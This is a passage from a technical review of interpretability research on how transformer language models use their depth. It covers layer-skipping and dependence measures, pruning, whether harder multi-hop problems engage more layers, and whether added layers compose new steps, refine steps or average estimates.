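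Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the updates made by later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though layers in both halves mattered about equally for the output probabilities. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important but mostly independent work. If so, the residual stream must already hold everything those layers need at the same time, and the researchers suggest that its width may be a bottleneck.

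The result also helps decide whether residual networks are better described as independent paths or as repeated refinement. The weak response in the second half fits independent paths better, but the strong response in the first half could come from either correction or composition.

One weakness of the measure is that it ignores the size of the removed update. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, updates are much smaller relative to the stream, so removing one disturbs the input of later layers less. If layers responded in proportion to the disturbance, removing an update 40% as long as the stream would have ten times the effect of removing one 4% as long. The late layers may therefore be as sensitive as the early ones but receive smaller changes from one another.

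### Effects on later positions

In a variant of the test, Csordás and colleagues picked a random position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and compared updates only at later positions. This shows whether computation at later positions uses the layer's output from earlier ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on updates at later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. It also changed the predictions at those positions much less than skipping early layers did. Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half doesn't compute results for reuse.

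Part of the difference comes from the architecture, because a late layer has fewer layers above it to carry its update to other positions. In an 80-layer model, 79 layers sit above layer 0, 20 above layer 59 and none above layer 79. This steady decline can't explain a sharp change near the middle, however. The test also leaves out any effect a late layer has through the tokens the model generates, because the text is the same in both runs.

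The pattern appears in many other models, with some exceptions:

- **Llama 3.1:** The 8B and 405B versions behave like the 70B one. Instruction tuning of the 70B model made all layers somewhat more important for later predictions but left the contrast between the halves.
- **Qwen 3:** The contrast is weaker in the 8B and 14B models. In the 32B model, the early layers seem not to build on one another's results from earlier positions. Around layer 40 the model starts to combine them, and a single layer moves most of the information.
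- **Qwen 2.5:** Hu and colleagues found weaker effects in the second half at every size from 1.5B to 32B, including in versions trained to reason at length.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also used ten GSM8K problems, mainly with Qwen3-8B, in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They found that skipping middle layers disturbed later updates most, even when they skipped a layer only while the model processed the question and used all layers to generate the answer. They report the same general pattern in four other models. Their results agree with those of Csordás and colleagues on the last layers but not on the first ones.

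The weak effect of late layers also appears outside text and next-token prediction. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, tested seven families of protein models, which read sequences of amino acids. Many of these models fill in hidden tokens and can attend in both directions, so they have no "later" positions in the usual sense. For these models, the team hid 15% of the tokens, skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at hidden tokens elsewhere.

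In most families, late layers had little effect on other positions. In the ESM2 family, the contrast between early and late layers became clear at 150 million parameters and grew with model size. ESM3 was the exception, with the weakest effects coming mainly from the earliest layers. All the models that fill in hidden tokens also had a second region of weak effects in the early layers, so they don't divide simply into an effective first half and an ineffective second half.

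### Finding direct connections

When layer 10 affects layer 30, it may do so directly or by changing the layers in between. To isolate direct effects, Csordás and colleagues left the normal run intact and subtracted one layer's update from the input of one later layer. As Zhang and colleagues write it, layer $l$ receives

$$\bar h_l = h_l-(h_{s+1}-h_s)$$

and only layer $l$ runs again. The relative change in its update then measures how much it uses layer $s$'s output directly.

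This local test can find connections that skipping misses because of self-repair. In the four-layer network that answers the question about Dallas, layer A writes "Texas", layer B is its backup and layer C uses "Texas" to write "say Austin". If the network skips A, B writes "Texas" instead, so C's update doesn't change and C looks independent of A. In the local test, the experimenter subtracts A's update from C's input, which removes "Texas", and C writes nothing, a relative change of 1.

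In Llama 3.1 70B, the local test showed scattered pairs of strongly connected layers, some far apart. Restricting the test to later positions picked out mechanisms that span several layers and tokens. Csordás and colleagues compare these to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mary", an induction head can make "Smith" a more likely next token. This requires two layers in sequence, because an earlier head must first record at "Smith" that the previous token was "Mary".

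The local test can also give false positives. Suppose the removed update is at right angles to the rest of the stream and has 60% of the full stream's length. What remains has 80% of the original length, so normalisation enlarges every other feature by a factor of 1.25. Layer $l$ may then write something different even if it never reads the direction that layer $s$ wrote to.

### What layers compute only together

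Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, extend the idea of dependence to groups of layers. Write $H_S(h)$ for the stream that results from running only the layers in the set $S$, in their normal order, on the input $h$. For two layers, they define the connected component as

$$U_{12}(h)=H_{12}(h)-H_1(h)-H_2(h)+h$$

The formula takes the result of both layers and subtracts what each does alone, then adds back the input because the subtraction removed it once too often. With $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the layers' updates, it simplifies to

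$$U_{12}(h)=F_2\big(h+F_1(h)\big)-F_2(h)$$

This is exactly the error from running the two layers in parallel. For three layers, the formula also removes everything that pairs of layers explain:

$$U_{123}=H_{123}-(H_{12}+H_{13}+H_{23})+(H_1+H_2+H_3)-h$$

Again only updates of the last layer remain:

$$U_{123}=F_3(H_{12})-F_3(H_1)-F_3(H_2)+F_3(h)$$

Suppose layer 3 writes 1 if both earlier layers have run and 0 otherwise. The component is then $1-0-0+0=1$. If each earlier layer instead writes 1 and layer 3 writes their sum, the component is $2-1-1+0=0$. In this second case, layer 3 depends on each earlier layer, but no part of its update requires both.

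Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs. To compare models and checkpoints, Kim and Lim divide the length of the component by the length of the update that the last layer of the group, $k$, writes after all the others have run:

$$\widehat U_T=\frac{\lVert U_T(h)\rVert}{\lVert F_k(H_{T\setminus\{k\}}(h))\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For neighbouring layers, this is the same ratio that Csordás and colleagues used, except that Kim and Lim average it instead of taking the maximum. It isn't the share of the update that comes from the interaction, and it can exceed 1.

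Taking the length also hides the direction of the effect. If either of two layers is enough for layer 3 to write 1, the component is $1-1-1+0=-1$, which has the same length as when layer 3 needs both. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar decomposition for a model's output score that keeps the sign, so it can distinguish backups from components that must work together. Such interactions can be large. In GPT-2 small, knocking out all 144 attention heads lowered the margin for the right name less than knocking out only the 26 heads in the circuit for completing "Mary".

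### How dependence grows and what happens without it

Kim and Lim measured the normalised component for groups of two to six neighbouring layers on Wikipedia text, at several points in the training of seven open models (five Pythia models, OLMo 1B and Amber 7B). In Pythia 6.9B, it rose from 0.30 with random weights to 0.54 after training on 134 billion tokens for pairs of layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. It grew in all seven models at every group size, though in Pythia 1.4B the growth began only after about 2 billion tokens.

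Before training, when a layer's weights are random and it performs no useful computation, removing the preceding layer still changes the layer's update by about 30%. Some dependence therefore comes simply from changing the input of a nonlinear function. Training adds the rise above that level.

Groups of six can have higher values than groups of three without having stronger interactions, because the component for $k$ layers combines $2^{k-1}$ versions of the last layer's update. If these versions were unrelated and equally long, their combination would be $\sqrt{2^{k-1}}$ times as long as one of them, which is 2 times for three layers and 5.7 times for six. That is a 2.8-fold increase, slightly more than the 2.6-fold rise measured in Pythia 6.9B, from 0.54 to 1.40. Kim and Lim advise comparing growth only within one group size.

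To see whether the component matters for the output, they subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer of the group and let the remaining layers run. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. The table shows the results for pairs, with the last two columns giving the factor by which perplexity rose:

| Model | Normalised component, start → end | Component deleted | Random vector subtracted |
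|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.43 → 0.69 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.35 → 0.58 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.30 → 0.55 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 218 | 18.6 |
| Amber 7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Deleting the component did more harm than the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size, but the margin varied greatly. For groups of three in Pythia 6.9B, deleting the component multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2 for the random vector. For groups of four in Amber 7B, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04.

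Amber's pairwise component is almost as large as Pythia 6.9B's, but deleting it does much less harm in Amber than in Pythia. The size of a dependence is thus a poor guide to its importance. Amber had been trained on about nine times as much text, which might have made it more robust, but the two models differ in other ways too.

Some of the factors look too large to be typical of the whole stack. Deleting the component of a pair is the same as running its two layers in parallel, and when González and colleagues did this to thirteen pairs of layers in Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.5. The largest factors probably come from a few groups near the bottom of the stack, where models are most sensitive.

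The random vector is also a weak control. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, perturbed the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 small. Completely random directions changed the predictions less than equally long differences between two realistic states, and directions that partly removed the original state changed them most. The connected component is a difference between realistic updates, and deleting it removes something already in the stream. Deleting even an unimportant part of an update might therefore do more harm than random noise. A better control would be to delete a part of the same update that is equally long but doesn't depend on earlier layers.

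### Dependence, similarity and safe removal

If dependence identifies the layers that matter, it should help in choosing which ones to prune. Kim and Lim compared dependence with representation similarity, measured by CKA. Pairs of layers with more similar states tended to have smaller connected components in all seven models, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.66. They then removed blocks of two, three or four consecutive layers, choosing either the block with the weakest dependence or the one with the greatest similarity.

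Removing the block chosen by similarity did less harm than removing the one chosen by dependence in 14 of the 21 comparisons. The reverse was true in six, and one was a tie. But the difference was usually small in the Pythia models, which account for most of these comparisons. In Amber, choosing by similarity could fail badly. Removing the two-layer block ranked safest by similarity raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the one ranked riskiest raised it only to 26.9. Removing the block with the weakest dependence raised it to 23.8.

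The dependence between layers can also fail to predict the effect of removing them. In Pythia 1B, layers 1 and 2 had the weakest connection of any neighbouring pair, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233. Removing the pair with the strongest connection raised it only to 90.6. Two nearly independent layers can both be essential because each makes a large contribution of its own.

### Do the two studies conflict?

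Csordás and colleagues found that late layers hardly affect one another, whereas Kim and Lim found that neighbouring layers become more dependent during training. The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Csordás and colleagues | Kim and Lim |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers | Pythia, OLMo and Amber, with 16–32 layers |
| Text | Mathematical word problems | Wikipedia |
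| Layers compared | Each layer with every later one | Groups of two to six neighbours |
| Summary | Largest change at any token | Average over tokens and groups |
| Comparison | First and second half of the stack | Early and late in training |

Both findings can be true of one model, because training could increase average dependence even if nearly all of the increase occurred in the first half of the layers. Kim and Lim's map of Pythia 410M suggests this pattern, since the strongest groups are in a band above the first few layers. In six of their seven models, the most strongly connected group of four is within layers 1 to 8.

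Kim and Lim's results for pairs of neighbouring layers fit less well with those of Csordás and colleagues. In five of the seven models, the most strongly connected pair is near the top, such as layers 29 and 30 of Amber's 32. Csordás and colleagues also found a few exceptional layers at the top of Llama 3.1 70B, but the pair results suggest that the last layers can respond strongly to their immediate neighbours even if most of the second half does not. Kim and Lim's method covers only neighbours, so it can't show whether late layers that are farther apart are independent. Running both tests on the same model and text, with separate results for each half, would show whether any disagreement remains.

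### Dependence without need

A network needs a certain number of layers for a task if no shallower network of the same width could do it equally well. Dependence between layers doesn't establish this, as a simple example shows. Take a network of 32 layers, each of which rotates a two-dimensional vector by the same angle $\theta$. If $R$ is the rotation and $I$ the identity, each layer's update is $(R-I)h$. Leaving out normalisation, the connected component of $k$ neighbouring layers is

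$$U_T(h)=(R-I)^k h$$

which is the term for the path through all $k$ layers in the path expansion. Multiplying a vector by $R-I$ changes its length by a factor of $2\sin(\theta/2)$, and a rotation leaves length unchanged, so the normalised component is

$$\widehat U_T=\big(2\sin(\theta/2)\big)^{k-1}$$

With $\theta=2.8$ degrees, this is 0.049 for a pair. Skipping any layer also changes every later update by 4.9%, so each layer depends on all the earlier ones. But together the 32 layers only turn the vector by 89.6 degrees, which one layer with the update $(R^{32}-I)h$ could also do.

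One might object that 0.049 is far below the values in trained models. A larger angle removes the objection:

| Rotation per layer | Component for pairs | Component for groups of six | One layer that does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8° | 0.049 | 0.0000003 | Rotation by 89.6° |
| 30° | 0.52 | 0.037 | Rotation by 240° |
| 60° | 1.00 | 1.00 | Rotation by 120° |

At 60 degrees, the component is 1 for every group size, yet a single layer is still enough. High values therefore can't prove that a network needs its depth, even when the groups are large.

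For the same network, similarity is misleading in the opposite direction. CKA ignores rotations, so it treats all 32 states as identical, and the effective depth by Gahtan and colleagues' measure is 1. But removing 16 of the 2.8-degree layers would leave the vector 44.8 degrees short of its full rotation. One layer could replace them all only if it learned the full rotation.

Small rotations are an extreme case of what *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes as incremental refinement along a smooth path. Real layers aren't linear, and a chain of nonlinear steps can be much harder to merge into one. For example, a layer could look up facts about Dallas's state without first finding "Texas", but it would have to store every combination of city and state fact separately. Whether a task needs depth therefore also depends on how much one layer can store.

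An experiment on real models comes close to merging layers in this way. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, removed a run of consecutive layers and replaced it with one matrix $T$. They chose $T$ so that, on a small sample of text, the stream after the replacement came as close as possible to the stream after the original run:

$$\hat h_i+m_iT\approx h_{i+n+1}$$

Here $\hat h_i$ is the stream after attention in the last layer before the gap, $m_i$ is that layer's MLP output, and $n$ is the number of removed layers. The matrix merges into the MLP's weights, so the shortened model has no extra step. Llama 2 7B kept 92.5% of its average score on ten benchmarks with a quarter of its layers replaced and no retraining.

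The removed layers very likely depended on one another to some degree, as neighbouring layers did in every model Kim and Lim measured. Yet one linear map could replace much of what they contributed to the scores on these tests. The map processes each token separately, so the remaining scores can't depend on any information that attention in the removed layers carried between tokens.

Scores fell unevenly across the benchmarks in that average. MMLU fell only from 46.8% to 46.4%, but HellaSwag fell from 71.3% to 59.4%. Shopkhoev and colleagues also found that replacing many more layers required retraining. A linear map therefore can't replace arbitrarily long runs of layers, though one ordinary layer, with attention and a nonlinear MLP, might replace longer runs than a linear map can.

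## Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model answers a multi-hop question one hop at a time, it should use more layers for questions with more hops. Using more layers for inputs that need more serial steps is called adaptive depth use. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) define it as effective depth that grows with the difficulty of the task.

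If a model used the same layers however many steps a problem had, that would count against composition, because a model that composes has to carry out later steps in later layers. The model would more likely be reaching the answer by a method with a fixed number of steps, such as recalling a memorised association.

Problems with more steps don't always need more layers. A model can shorten some chains by working on several parts at once. If a story connects two relatives through eight family links, the model could combine the links in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in three rounds instead of seven. That doesn't work for a chain of facts, because the model can't look up John Lennon's spouse before it has worked out that the question is about John Lennon. A long written answer also spreads the steps over many forward passes, each of which may need to do only one or two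 steps.

### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues tested for adaptive depth use with a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

They measured each layer's importance with their test that skips a layer only up to a chosen position, here a point in the answer, and averaged the effect on later layers' updates at the positions after it. A second version used the change in output probabilities instead. If harder problems relied more on late layers, $d$ should rise with difficulty.

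The experiment used mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, which sorts them by difficulty, and questions from MQuAKE, which have a known number of hops. It used 20 random examples for each difficulty level or number of hops. The score did not increase with either one in Llama 3.1 70B, the 8B version, or three Qwen 3 models.

The score is not very sensitive to changes in a few layers. Suppose the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model each have an importance of 1 and the other 40 each have 0.1. The score is then 24.1. If another hop made layers 41 to 45 five times as important, the score would rise only to 25.0. That increase could easily be missed with 20 questions per group. If scores for single questions had a standard deviation of three layers, the difference between two group averages would have a standard error of 0.95.

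A more serious problem is that the score counts only effects on later positions. Suppose that, at the last token of the question, layer 30 computes "Texas" and layer 60 turns it into "Austin". The text stays the same when layer 60 is skipped, so later positions can still read "Austin" from it and might barely be affected. The score would then give almost no weight to the layer that completed the composition.

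### Erasing a token's information

Csordás and colleagues also used residual erasure, which shows how long the model keeps using information from a token. They replaced the state at one position and layer with an average state from GSM8K, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the largest change in the output probabilities at any answer token.

In a problem like (7 + 5) − 6, a model that adds first and subtracts second doesn't need the 6 until the addition is done. Erasing the 6 should therefore still affect the prediction at layers where erasing the 7 or the 5 no longer does. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, all the tokens of an arithmetic question mattered equally until about the middle layer. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again had little effect. Llama 3.1 70B behaved the same way. Qwen 3 models used more layers, but didn't use more of them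 for later steps. Integrated gradients, a method that attributes a prediction to internal states by adding up gradients, gave similar results.

These results come from individual prompts, and erasure can't show when the model uses information it has already copied to another position. For example, attention might copy the 6 to the last position in layer 10, where it stays in the residual stream until layer 20 subtracts it. Erasing the original 6 after layer 10 would then change nothing. Erasing the last position disrupts the prediction at every layer, because the output head reads from there. The test therefore can't show which late layers contribute to the answer at that position, where the final step probably happens.

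Finetuning didn't clearly change this behaviour. After Csordás and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps, its later layers seemed to matter more. But the effect was limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer, and erasure showed no significant shift. Models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps.

### Harder benchmarks and reasoning models

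Hu and colleagues compared three benchmarks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag's everyday scenes, GSM8K's word problems and the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. They also tested whether models trained for long written reasoning use more depth per token. For each of four sizes of Qwen 2.5, they compared a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The table uses their threshold based on the cosine between updates and the residual stream, and averages the resulting effective depth, as a share of the stack, over the four sizes:

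| Type of model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Trained for long reasoning | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

All three model types have a slightly higher value on AIME than on HellaSwag, a difference of about two layers in a 48-layer model. But GSM8K falls between the two only for the reasoning models, so the values don't follow difficulty consistently. The logit lens thresholds don't either. From HellaSwag to AIME, the average threshold over all twelve models rose from 0.86 to 0.89 when measured by KL divergence but fell from 0.93 to 0.92 when measured by top-five overlap.

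Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more layers for harder problems. They also find no gain in effective depth in the reasoning models, so they attribute those models' better results to longer text rather than deeper computation at each token. That explanation is plausible for these models, which DeepSeek made by further training existing Qwen models, but it is less well supported for models that learn to reason in some other way.

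### Family stories with one-word answers

Curth and colleagues at Microsoft Research designed a task that requires the model to answer in a single token. They generated stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, in this case "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model has to complete with one of 14 family relations. They generated 100 stories for each number of hops from 2 to 10, and included no irrelevant facts. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

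The team first applied the logit lens at the last position. In every model, family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for all stories. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters, it started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

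This looks like adaptive depth use, but uncertainty could produce some of the same pattern. Predictions are usually less certain for long stories, and an answer with a small lead may reach the top of the ranking at a later layer even if it needs no additional step. Accuracy can also fall in the final layers. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the 10-hop stories right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last one, where its top prediction was often a blank line. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model needed a different prompt format.

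They then used causal patching, which tracks how information moves between positions. They changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, for example from "brother" to "uncle". While running the changed story, they replaced the state at one position and layer with the state from the original. If $m$ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, then

$$\mathrm{recovery} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{changed}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

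When the margins are 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 1 after patching, recovery is 0.5. Patching the changed word works only in layers before its information has moved to later positions, and patching the last position works only after the information has arrived there. The layers in between, where neither works well, pass the information along and combine it.

In longer stories, information left the changed word in earlier layers. Curth and colleagues conclude that pretrained models use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer. The evidence is mixed, however, because information also tended to reach the last position earlier, so the whole process might have shifted to earlier layers without using more of them. In a second set of stories with more varied relations, information still left the word earlier but no longer reached the last position earlier,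 which fits their conclusion better.

The main patching stories also require fewer serial steps than they have hops. The original stories contained only brothers and sisters, and the changed versions had one father, mother, uncle or aunt. A brother's brother is still a brother, so adding siblings usually doesn't change the answer. A model could solve a long story by checking whether it includes a relation other than brother or sister and whether the last person is male or female.

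### Adaptation after finetuning

Finetuning on the stories produced clearer adaptation. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, replacing the names with "Person1", "Person2" and so on to stop the models from memorising families. They used both full finetuning, which changed all the weights, and LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and changed only the attention.

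With both full finetuning and LoRA, longer chains made the models start mixing information in earlier layers and finish in later ones. The range of layers widened at both ends, which is stronger evidence than the shift in pretrained models. The fully finetuned models used more of their layers for this mixing. Their accuracy, measured with the lens, rose in later layers for longer stories, especially in the larger models. With LoRA, accuracy rose at similar layers for all story lengths.

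Full finetuning produced the clearest adaptation, but it raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 15.6 to over 1,000, while LoRA raised it only to 15.7. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model can't use all its layers for a relational task because it needs some for other work, such as joining word pieces in the early layers.

Models that adapted their depth by the lens measure also didn't generalise better. On stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training, the LoRA models kept their accuracy, while the fully finetuned models lost some. Curth and colleagues propose that these models had already used their full depth in training. But the long stories contain more siblings and may have other shortcuts, so the LoRA models' accuracy doesn't prove that they performed 15 steps.

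### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measure depth use. Curth and colleagues also calculated the size and direction of layer updates on their family stories, much as Hu and colleagues had done on benchmarks. In pretrained models, the differences between short and long stories were small and varied between model families. A study using only these measures would probably have found no adaptive depth use in the stories either.

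The depth score $d$ could fall even when a model uses more layers. If the model handles a longer chain by starting to combine information earlier, its early layers become more important, which lowers $d$. Csordás and colleagues were looking for a greater role for late layers, and their results are better evidence against such a shift than against adaptation in general.

Averaging over answer tokens can also hide an effect. If 5 tokens in a 200-token solution each need 10 more layers than usual, the average rises by only a quarter of a layer. Most tokens in a competition solution are ordinary words and copied symbols, which may be no harder to predict than those in an easy one. Curth and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring one token per story.

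Difficulty labels are another weak point, because neither the benchmarks of Hu and colleagues nor the levels in MATH measure how many serial steps are needed in one forward pass. An AIME problem may be hard because the right approach is difficult to find, and a model that writes its solution down doesn't have to complete the whole chain of reasoning at any single token. MQuAKE does count hops, so the flat depth score on it is more informative, though the small sample and the focus on later positions still limit it. The family stories also count hops, but the number of hops need not equal the number of serial steps, because the stories include siblings and relations can be combined in pairs.

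Sample size explains less. Curth and colleagues used 100 stories per length for the lens but at most 30 per configuration for patching, not many more than the 20 examples that Csordás and colleagues used.

### Tracing two hops through the layers

Tests of particular questions show that models sometimes chain two lookups within one pass. In the Dallas example from Lindsey and colleagues, replacing the Texas features with California features from a matching question about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". Suppressing "Dallas" led the model to name other state capitals, while suppressing "capital" led it to words that were not capitals. Substituting a place that is not a US state also worked, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The second lookup, from place to capital, evidently works with different inputs, which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain.

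*Hopping Too Late* covers many more questions but gives less direct evidence of how each answer arose. Its dataset has 82,020 two-hop queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The researchers removed a query if the model could answer it without the song's title or without the word "performer", since that would suggest a shortcut. They then used Patchscopes, which inserts an internal state into another prompt and lets the model describe the entity it represents. They looked for the intermediate entity (John Lennon) at the end of the song title, and for the answer (Yoko Ono) at the last token. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable, for queries the model answered correctly:

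| Model | Layers | Intermediate entity | Answer | Answer, share of stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 51% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 38% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 44% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 38% |

On average, both hops were complete by about the middle of the stack. This fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that the second half of the layers does little composition. It also means two-hop questions can't test whether a model would use its later layers for a longer chain. In Llama 3 70B, the first MLP whose top token was the answer was at layer 68 on average, far above the layer where the answer became readable. The layers in between may mostly carry the answer or convert it to the output head's format.

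These layer numbers are approximate. Patchscopes runs the inserted state through further layers, which might complete a lookup that the model had not yet completed. It also found the intermediate entity in only 46–75% of the correctly answered queries, so the averages leave out the rest, some of which the model may have answered by another route.

*Hopping Too Late* attributes many failures to a first hop that finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. The layer measurements partly support this: the intermediate entity became readable later in failed queries than in successful ones in four of the six models, but earlier in the other two. Feeding a late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of failed queries. However, a query counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some successes could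 be due to chance. Still, many of the failures probably occurred because the second fact was stored in layers that were too early, not because the models had too few layers.

### Longer chains

For longer chains, researchers have mostly measured accuracy rather than traced the computation. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested models on graph path-finding problems that require a fixed number of planning steps in one forward pass. Without training on the intermediate steps, tiny transformers learned to take up to three steps, and finetuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to take up to five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt.

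A strategy that a model had learned with at most five steps also worked for up to eight. The models therefore had room for at least three more steps than they could learn from final answers alone. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) calls layer depth the primary bottleneck for unwritten reasoning, and a model with too few layers must fail on a long enough chain. But Xu's result suggests that training limited these models to fewer steps than their depth allowed.

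The results for facts are weaker. In the birth-year tests of *Physics of Language Models*, every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-hop questions, but only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% on the two-hop ones. Their advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. The researchers expect that larger models with more training could do better, and that three-hop questions would need even larger training runs.

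### Better answers without greater depth

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Curth and colleagues tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, and *Hopping Too Late* used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models can answer harder questions without written reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls, and that some architectural changes also improve it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same link with perplexity.

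Better answers could come from longer chains of computation or from more reliable steps. If a model takes five steps and gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the whole chain correctly 33% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% increases that to 77% without adding steps or layers.

A model with room to store second copies of more facts could also answer more two-hop questions without taking more steps. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reports that transformers seem to need to learn each fact twice to answer questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" without writing out the intermediate step. This is probably because the same fact may have to serve as the first hop in one question and the second in another, and the two lookups happen in different layers.

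High accuracy can also come from shortcuts. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained several versions of one model on multi-hop graph problems. The standard version did well on problems of familiar lengths, but it relied largely on local features of the graph and did poorly on longer chains. Two versions that reused their internal states in a loop generalised better, and their states changed in a way consistent with searching the graph outwards from the start. Accuracy on familiar lengths alone would not have revealed this difference.

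To find out whether newer models use more effective depth, researchers would have to repeat the interventions on them. For example, they could extend the layer-by-layer replacement of "Texas" with "California" to each intermediate entity in four-hop questions, then compare the last layers at which a replacement still changes the answer in two models. If the stronger model only makes the same steps more reliable, those layers should be at about the same relative depth in both models. If it has learned to build longer chains, it should handle questions with more hops, and the last layer at which a replacement changes the answer should come later as hops are added.

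## What additional layers add: new steps, finer steps or averaging

Deeper language models are usually better. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models from a public leaderboard and found that the number of layers helped to predict their scores even after controlling for other measures of scale. Additional layers could help in three ways:

- Composition: they carry out further serial steps, for which a shallower model has no room.
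- Finer steps: they divide the same gradual change into smaller steps, and so follow its ideal path more closely.
- Averaging: they make more noisy estimates of the same result, and the errors partly cancel.

Only composition lets a model build longer chains of intermediate results. Layers that take finer steps still have to run in order, but layers that only average could in principle run in parallel.

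### What each account predicts

Under composition, the first 28 layers of a 48-layer model could do the same work as a 28-layer model, with the other 20 layers building on the result. The effect on the loss then depends on how many steps the tokens in the text need. If a share $q(L)$ of tokens needs more than $L$ steps, and a model with $L$ layers has an additional loss $\delta$ on each of them, limited depth adds $\delta\, q(L)$ to the average loss. This term falls exponentially with depth if each added layer halves $q(L)$, but it could follow almost any other curve.

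For finer steps, imagine an ideal path $h(s)$ from the embedding at $s=0$ to the final state at $s=1$. A model with $L$ layers takes $L$ straight steps along it:

$$h\!\left(s+\tfrac1L\right) = h(s) + \tfrac1L\,h'(s) + \tfrac{1}{2L^2}\,h''(s) + \dots$$

Each update is about $h'(s)/L$, so updates shrink as depth grows, and neighbouring ones point in nearly the same direction. Each step misses the curve by an amount proportional to $1/L^2$. After $L$ steps, the total error is proportional to $1/L$ if the individual errors all point the same way, but only to $\sqrt{L}/L^2 = 1/L^{3/2}$ if they are independent. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error in the final state, because its gradient there is zero. The loss from limited depth is therefore proportional to $1/L^2$ if the errors all point the same way and to $1/L^3$ if they are independent.

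For averaging, suppose the stack as a whole should add a vector $v$. Each layer estimates all of $v$ with an error $e_i$ and writes $1/L$ of its estimate:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{v+e_i}{L} = v + \frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L} e_i$$

If the errors are independent, average to zero and have a mean squared length of $\sigma^2$, the products of different errors cancel on average. The squared error of the sum is then

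$$\frac{1}{L^2}\cdot L\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

and the loss falls as $1/L$. Independence matters here. If any two errors had a correlation of 0.1, the squared error could never fall below $0.1\,\sigma^2$, however many layers the model had.

| | Composition | Finer steps | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of updates | No fixed relation to $L$ | $1/L$ | $1/L$ |
| Neighbouring updates | No fixed relation | Nearly parallel | A shared part plus unrelated errors |
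| Loss from limited depth | Depends on the text | $1/L^2$ to $1/L^3$ | $1/L$ |

### Matching the layers of two models

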